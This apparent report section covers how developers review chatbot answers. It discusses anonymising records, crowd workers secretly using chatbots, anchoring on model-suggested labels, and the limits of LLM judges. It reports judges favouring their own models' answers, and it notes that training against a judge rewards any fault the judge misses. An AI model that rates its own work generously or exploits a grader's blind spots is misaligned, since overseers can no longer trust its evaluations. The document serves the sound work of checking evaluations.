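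Removing names from the data would not have addressed the customers' concern, because they wanted to keep secret what they were working on. A developer can instead require a service to report any change of ownership, and reserve the right to end the contract and have its files deleted. It can also divide a project among several services so that each learns less about the developer's plans, but reviewers would then see less of the product and might miss faults that appear only across several answers.

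### Removing identifiers

HIPAA offers two ways to remove identifying details so that its privacy restrictions no longer apply. A qualified expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Alternatively, the clinic can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, most places smaller than a state, and all dates except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

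The second method can remove facts that a reviewer needs. Suppose a patient started a new medicine on 3 March and fainted on 5 March. If both dates become "2026", a pharmacist cannot tell whether the patient fainted after two days or several months. Replacing the dates with "day 1" and "day 3" would preserve the two-day gap. In the tenancy case, the developer should remove the address but keep "England", or a lawyer will not know which law applies.

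Software also misses identifiers. If each record contains ten and the software finds 99% of them, about 10% of records will be left with at least one, assuming the misses are independent. Ordinary words can identify people too, as when a user mentions being the only vet on a small island. People can check the software's work, but they have to see the original records to do it, and they miss details too, as some of Centific's annotators did.

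### Invented cases

An invented case avoids most privacy problems if nobody can recognise a real person in it. A comment on the American Bar Association's confidentiality rule allows lawyers to discuss a hypothetical case if there is no reasonable likelihood that listeners could identify the client. Changing a name is not enough if a local newspaper reported the rest of the story.

Invented cases tend to be tidier than real ones. A lawyer writing a tenant's question knows which facts matter and will probably include them, whereas real tenants often leave them out. A chatbot could then do well in the test without having to ask any questions. The writer also can't deliberately include a danger that nobody has thought of. Developers can make the cases more realistic by copying the gaps and misunderstandings in real conversations, but someone with permission has to read those conversations first.

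### Locked workspaces

In a locked workspace, reviewers open records on a remote system that prevents them from downloading, copying or printing the files. The system can also log who opened each file. This makes it harder for reviewers to steal large numbers of records, though it cannot stop someone from photographing the screen.

If the workspace also blocks the internet, a pharmacist can't look up a drug interaction and a lawyer can't check whether a statute has changed. They may then guess, or search on their phones and type in details from the record. The developer should put current drug references or legal databases inside the workspace and test whether reviewers can do the job with them. It should apply the same restrictions to any monitoring software, which would otherwise store unprotected pictures of the record.

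### Reviewers inside the hospital or firm

A hospital can ask its own pharmacists to review its chatbot, and a law firm can ask its own lawyers. The records then don't have to leave the organisation, and reviewers can consult the full file. The organisation should still limit access to people who need it, because a pharmacist may know the patient personally.

Internal reviewers are fewer and have other work. They may share local habits, such as a way of writing prescriptions that an outsider would find confusing. They may also be reluctant to criticise a product their managers have just bought. Removing their names from the reports could make criticism easier, but it would not provide an outsider's view.

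A hospital can combine internal and outside review. Suppose its pharmacists read 200 real chatbot conversations and find that the chatbot sometimes overlooks the paracetamol in cold remedies. They could invent ten conversations with the same fault and send those to outside pharmacists, who would judge how dangerous the answers are and what the chatbot should have asked. Only the hospital could say how often the fault occurs, because that requires counting cases in the real records.

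## What happens when reviewers use AI, or AI does the reviewing?

A hospital that sends invented conversations to outside pharmacists wants their own judgement, but a pharmacist can paste a conversation into a chatbot and send back the chatbot's verdict. If several pharmacists ask the same chatbot, the hospital pays for several copies of one opinion. Five independent reviewers who are each right 75% of the time reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time. If two of them copy the same wrong verdict from a chatbot, the majority is right only when the other three are all right, which happens 42% of the time.

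Some developers openly show reviewers a model's suggested labels, and others use an LLM judge in place of most of the reviewers.

### Undisclosed chatbot use

Early estimates of chatbot use by crowd workers come from the summer of 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. To detect chatbot text, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It was right about 99% of the time in tests. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as machine-written, including 15 (33%) that it rated at least 98% likely to be machine-written.

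The estimate of 33–46% is imprecise because only 44 workers took part, and the confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records give some evidence that the classifier was accurate. They showed that workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third used a chatbot (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then tested ways to reduce this in an experiment with 720 people. The estimate was 27.6% with no countermeasures and fell to 24.0% when they directly asked people not to use AI. It fell to about 16% when they also either blocked copy and paste or showed the abstract as an image.

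Asking people afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT caught few of those who had. Strict checks, such as for impossibly fast completion or leftover text from ChatGPT's website, identified 31 users, but only 11 of them admitted it. The direct request also had a drawback. Among summaries that the classifier labelled as human-written, those by people who had received the request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, although undetected chatbot help may have improved some of the others.

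Those figures are more than three years old. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every written answer, left traces of a chatbot's menus, or admitted using AI. On the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%.

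The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised fraud, since 40.8% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. Mechanical Turk has since closed, but some of its workers have probably moved to other marketplaces. The drop on Prolific from a third to 8% does not show that people there became more honest, because giving an opinion about drones is easier than summarising a medical paper, and the two teams detected chatbot use differently.

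Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copy and paste instead, but still estimated that at least 27.5% of people used a chatbot. Useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence, replaced some of the pasting and made up 29.4% of responses. Developers should therefore judge such measures by the quality of the responses as well as by how much chatbot use they prevent.

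For expert platforms, the evidence is anecdotal. One case is the retail expert who told Dzieza about using chatbots under Mercor's shrinking time limits. A forum user called Infrapink reposted parts of a press article that quotes two more anonymous workers. One said that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. The other had secretly used AI for tasks at Outlier, then was promoted to a job that included catching people who did the same. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that monitoring software took at random moments. These second-hand accounts don't show how common AI use is, but they show a weakness in the checks, since a screenshot cannot capture a chatbot on the reviewer's phone.

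### Do people use chatbots for simple labels?

None of these rates applies directly to a reviewer who only clicks "safe" or "unsafe". A chatbot can save several minutes when the task is writing a summary, but it saves little time on judging a short exchange, because copying the exchange into the chatbot may take as long as reading it. It saves more when the conversation is longer or the question is harder. Chatbot use is also harder to detect in this kind of review, since a click has no writing style and the reviewer doesn't need to paste anything back.

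Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check whether people had understood a paragraph. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. The researchers suggest that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Nearly all the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so the gap may be due as much to that marketplace as to chatbot use. Still, a developer that finds chatbot text in reviewers' explanations of their labels should check the labels too.

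AI agents that operate a web browser could make cheating on simple labels much easier, because the worker wouldn't have to copy anything. Xu and Malkin found no participants using one in 2025. When they tried three agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to complete surveys meant for people. Other agents may not refuse, so a developer could run popular chatbots on its gold items and look for reviewers who repeatedly make the same unusual mistakes as one of them.

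### Showing reviewers a suggested label

When reviewers use AI openly, the developer at least knows that a label may have come from a model. But people who check a model's suggestions tend to accept them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people on Prolific. In the main experiment, the annotators read 200 excerpts from community discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. They tagged each excerpt with any of 20 themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlights already on the screen.

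People who saw GPT-4's suggestions took an average of 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for people without help. They also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain some of the difference. They felt more confident in their work and said they understood the task better, but they failed test questions about as often as people without help.

When annotators couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the tags it would have suggested. That rose to 81–87%, depending on the display, when they could see them. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19 when annotators saw the plain list.

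The researchers then graded GPT-4's tags against both sets of human labels, using the F1 score, which falls when a model misses a tag or adds a wrong one. The same tags scored 0.47 against the labels from people who worked without help and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Some of the changes may have been improvements. The themes were open to interpretation, and unaided annotators often disagreed, so their majority was not a perfect standard. Experts might also resist bad suggestions better than crowd workers, but the experiment did not test this. Even so, a developer cannot judge how good its model is using labels that the model has influenced. It also cannot rely on agreement between reviewers, which will rise simply because they have all seen the same suggestion.

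For the toothache answer, the reviewer should choose a label before seeing the model's. If the model's output then shows that six tablets plus four add up to 5 grams, the reviewer can change the label and explain why. The developer keeps both labels, so it benefits from the model's arithmetic without losing the reviewer's independent judgement.

### The case for LLM judges

Developers that use an LLM judge skip human review for most answers, mainly because there are so many. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on PhysAssistBench, which measures how well models help doctors with patients' records. Each model answered 1,296 requests in both English and Chinese, for a total of 36,288 answers. Having an expert read each answer once would have cost about $400,000, assuming each reading took ten minutes of a pharmacist's time, at $11. A judge can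 also reread everything whenever the developer changes its policy, and it spares people from reading abuse. If it runs on the developer's own computers, confidential records need not go to outside reviewers.

LLM judges can also grade about as consistently as professionals on some tasks. In Kumar and colleagues' study of emotional support, language models agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in medicine in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Their test, MedQADE, has 3,800 exam-style questions in German, each with one blank to fill. Five models answered every question. Physicians and nine LLM judges marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. On a question about which vitamin helps blood to clot, "vitamin K" would be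 correct, but "fat-soluble vitamins" would be too vague.

Ten physicians marked the same 200 questions. The best AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority view. Each physician's kappa with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709. The weakest AI judge, a much smaller model, reached 0.327, so a developer has to test the judge it plans to use.

These results come from an easier task than reviewing the toothache answer. Each answer was a word or short phrase, and both the physicians and the judges could see a reference answer. The comparison also left out the few answers on which the physicians had no majority, which were probably among the hardest to judge.

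### Judges that never abstain

Physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% of answers on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, including the two that agreed most closely with the physicians, which never abstained.

Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of answers, roughly as often as an individual physician did, but it never abstained. A physician's abstention shows the developer which answer needs a specialist, so a developer using a judge that never abstains has to find the doubtful answers some other way, for example by running a second judge from another company and sending an expert the answers on which the two differ.

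Philipp and colleagues also found that judges often favoured their own answers. Five of the nine judges had also answered the questions, and four of these marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth marked its own answers correct less often than they did. In most cases, judges also favoured answers by closely related models. A bias of that size could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores, so a developer should avoid using a model to judge itself or closely related models.

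### A judge that matched people and one that did not

PhysAssistBench used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. The model was given the correct information from the patient's record and marked each answer against a short list of yes-or-no rubric items, such as whether the answer reported the right values and whether it invented any facts. To check the judge, eight trained annotators marked one model's answers on 3,864 rubric items. The judge gave the same mark on 3,685 of them, or 95.37%.

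The 95.37% figure is raw agreement, but chance explains little of it. The model whose answers were marked passed about 70% of the items across the whole test. If the judge and the annotators each passed 70% of this sample, kappa would be about 0.89.

However, the annotators were AI and language researchers, not physicians. A physician checked whether the scenarios were realistic but did not check the judge's marks. The result shows that the judge could compare an answer with a record about as well as a careful non-specialist, but not that a physician would have accepted the medical reasoning in the answers.

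*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the study of the Polish exam, had a much worse result. Three models each wrote a legal judgment for the exam that qualifies people to decide public procurement disputes. The official examiners marked the three judgments. OpenAI's GPT-4o also marked them, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| Model that wrote the paper | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners' mark for use of the law (out of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for use of the law (out of 30) |
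|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The examiners failed all three papers, while GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. GPT-4o also barely distinguished between them. GPT-4.1 beat Bielik, a smaller Polish model, by 29 points in the examiners' marking but by only three in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o gave each paper 8 out of 10 for style and language, and the examiners gave 7, 7 and 3. They differed much more on the use of the law, where papers had cited articles that did not exist or did not apply. The examiners admitted that the papers had looked sound to them too until they read more closely.

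Three papers are too few to show how generous LLM judges are in general, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The same caution applies to *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' labels with experts' in finance, law and biomedicine. Four models averaged 64–69% accuracy, and today's would probably do better. The variation between tasks is the more useful finding. GPT-4o got 84.5% of the labels right on a set of contracts but only 44.5% on another set of legal texts. A developer that has tested a judge on one kind of legal question should test it again before using it on another.

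### Why are narrow questions easier to automate?

PhysAssistBench's judge had to answer questions such as whether a blood-test result in the answer matched the one in the record. Graders of the Polish exam had to give a single mark out of 30 for whether a paper used "existing, necessary and applicable laws". They had to check that each law existed, decide whether it applied, identify any missing laws, and weigh the faults against one another. A grader could skip any of these steps and still give a plausible mark.

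The two studies used different judges, subjects and languages, so comparing them doesn't prove that narrow questions caused the better result. But PhysAssistBench's own figures also suggest that narrow questions help. The judge agreed with the annotators on 96–97% of items about facts, and on 91–94% of items that take more interpretation, which asked whether an answer made proper use of earlier parts of the conversation.

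For the toothache answer, an LLM judge could reliably mark three items:

- The answer states that the limit is 4 grams in 24 hours.
- It works out that the man has already taken 3 grams.
- It tells him not to take four more tablets.

The question "Is this answer safe?" is harder, because the judge must first identify that the tablets need adding up. Narrow items also make mistakes easier to trace. If the judge wrongly passes the second item, the developer can see that the judge has trouble with the sum, whereas an overall score of 8 out of 10 would not show the reason.

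Splitting the verdict into separate items does not remove all the risk. PhysAssistBench used about 4.5 items per answer. If the disagreements were spread at random, the judge and the annotators would have differed on at least one item in about a fifth of the answers. A wrong mark on a useful extra matters little, but one on an overdose can change the verdict. The items themselves can also be wrong. AI agents drafted the rubrics for PhysAssistBench, and the annotators had to revise 8% of the items, which a judge would otherwise have applied as consistently as the rest.

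Some items are hard to judge even when they are narrow. PRBench's experts, for example, often disagreed on single yes-or-no criteria. Someone has to clarify the disputed criteria before a judge can apply them reliably.

### Why does agreement with people not prove that a judge is right?

An AI judge can agree with people on almost everything and still miss one kind of danger every time. Suppose that 1,000 answers include 100 that are plainly dangerous and 20 that recommend an overdose detectable only by arithmetic. Expert reviewers flag all 120. The judge flags only the 100, missing every overdose because it doesn't do the arithmetic. Its raw agreement with the experts is still 98%, and its kappa is about 0.90. A developer should therefore report a judge's results separately for each kind of harm.

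Comparing an AI judge with human reviewers will also miss any mistake they both make, and language models may well share people's misconceptions because they are trained on text people wrote. Wrong reference answers, like some in Humanity's Last Exam, will cause a judge to make errors too.

Near-unanimity among AI judges is weak evidence that they are right, even after discussion. Tseng and colleagues had groups of three models discuss their labels and try to agree. Accuracy rose, and the models agreed almost completely after two rounds, but groups sometimes settled on a wrong label when one model had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, even when another model had given a correct label or a valid reason.

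A judge that has agreed with people so far may also stop doing so. Du and colleagues checked their judge on answers from only one of the 14 models, and a model with a different style might make mistakes that the judge misses. The risk is greater if the developer trains its model to score well with the judge, because the training will reward any fault the judge misses.

### What is left for the experts?

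Once an AI judge does most of the grading, experts mark far fewer answers but have more influence over each result. For example, one pharmacist writes and tests the rubric. A second pharmacist labels a test set without seeing the judge's marks, and the developer uses these labels to decide whether the judge is good enough. The developer and the second pharmacist need to repeat the test when the judge, the model or the policy changes.

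Experts also have to read some of the answers that the judge passed. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 answers about medicines, flagging 200 and passing 9,800. A pharmacist reads all 200 flagged answers and 300 of the passed ones, chosen at random. At $11 each, this costs about $5,500, compared with $110,000 for reading everything. If none of the 300 is dangerous, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed answers are, but 1% is still 98 answers. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 readings, at a cost of about $33,000, so the developer should keep extra readings for the riskiest subjects.

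When the pharmacist finds a dangerous answer that the judge passed, they need to find out why. For example, if the chatbot overlooked the paracetamol in a cold remedy, the rubric may have had no item about other medicines. The pharmacist can then add one and have the judge regrade all 10,000 answers.
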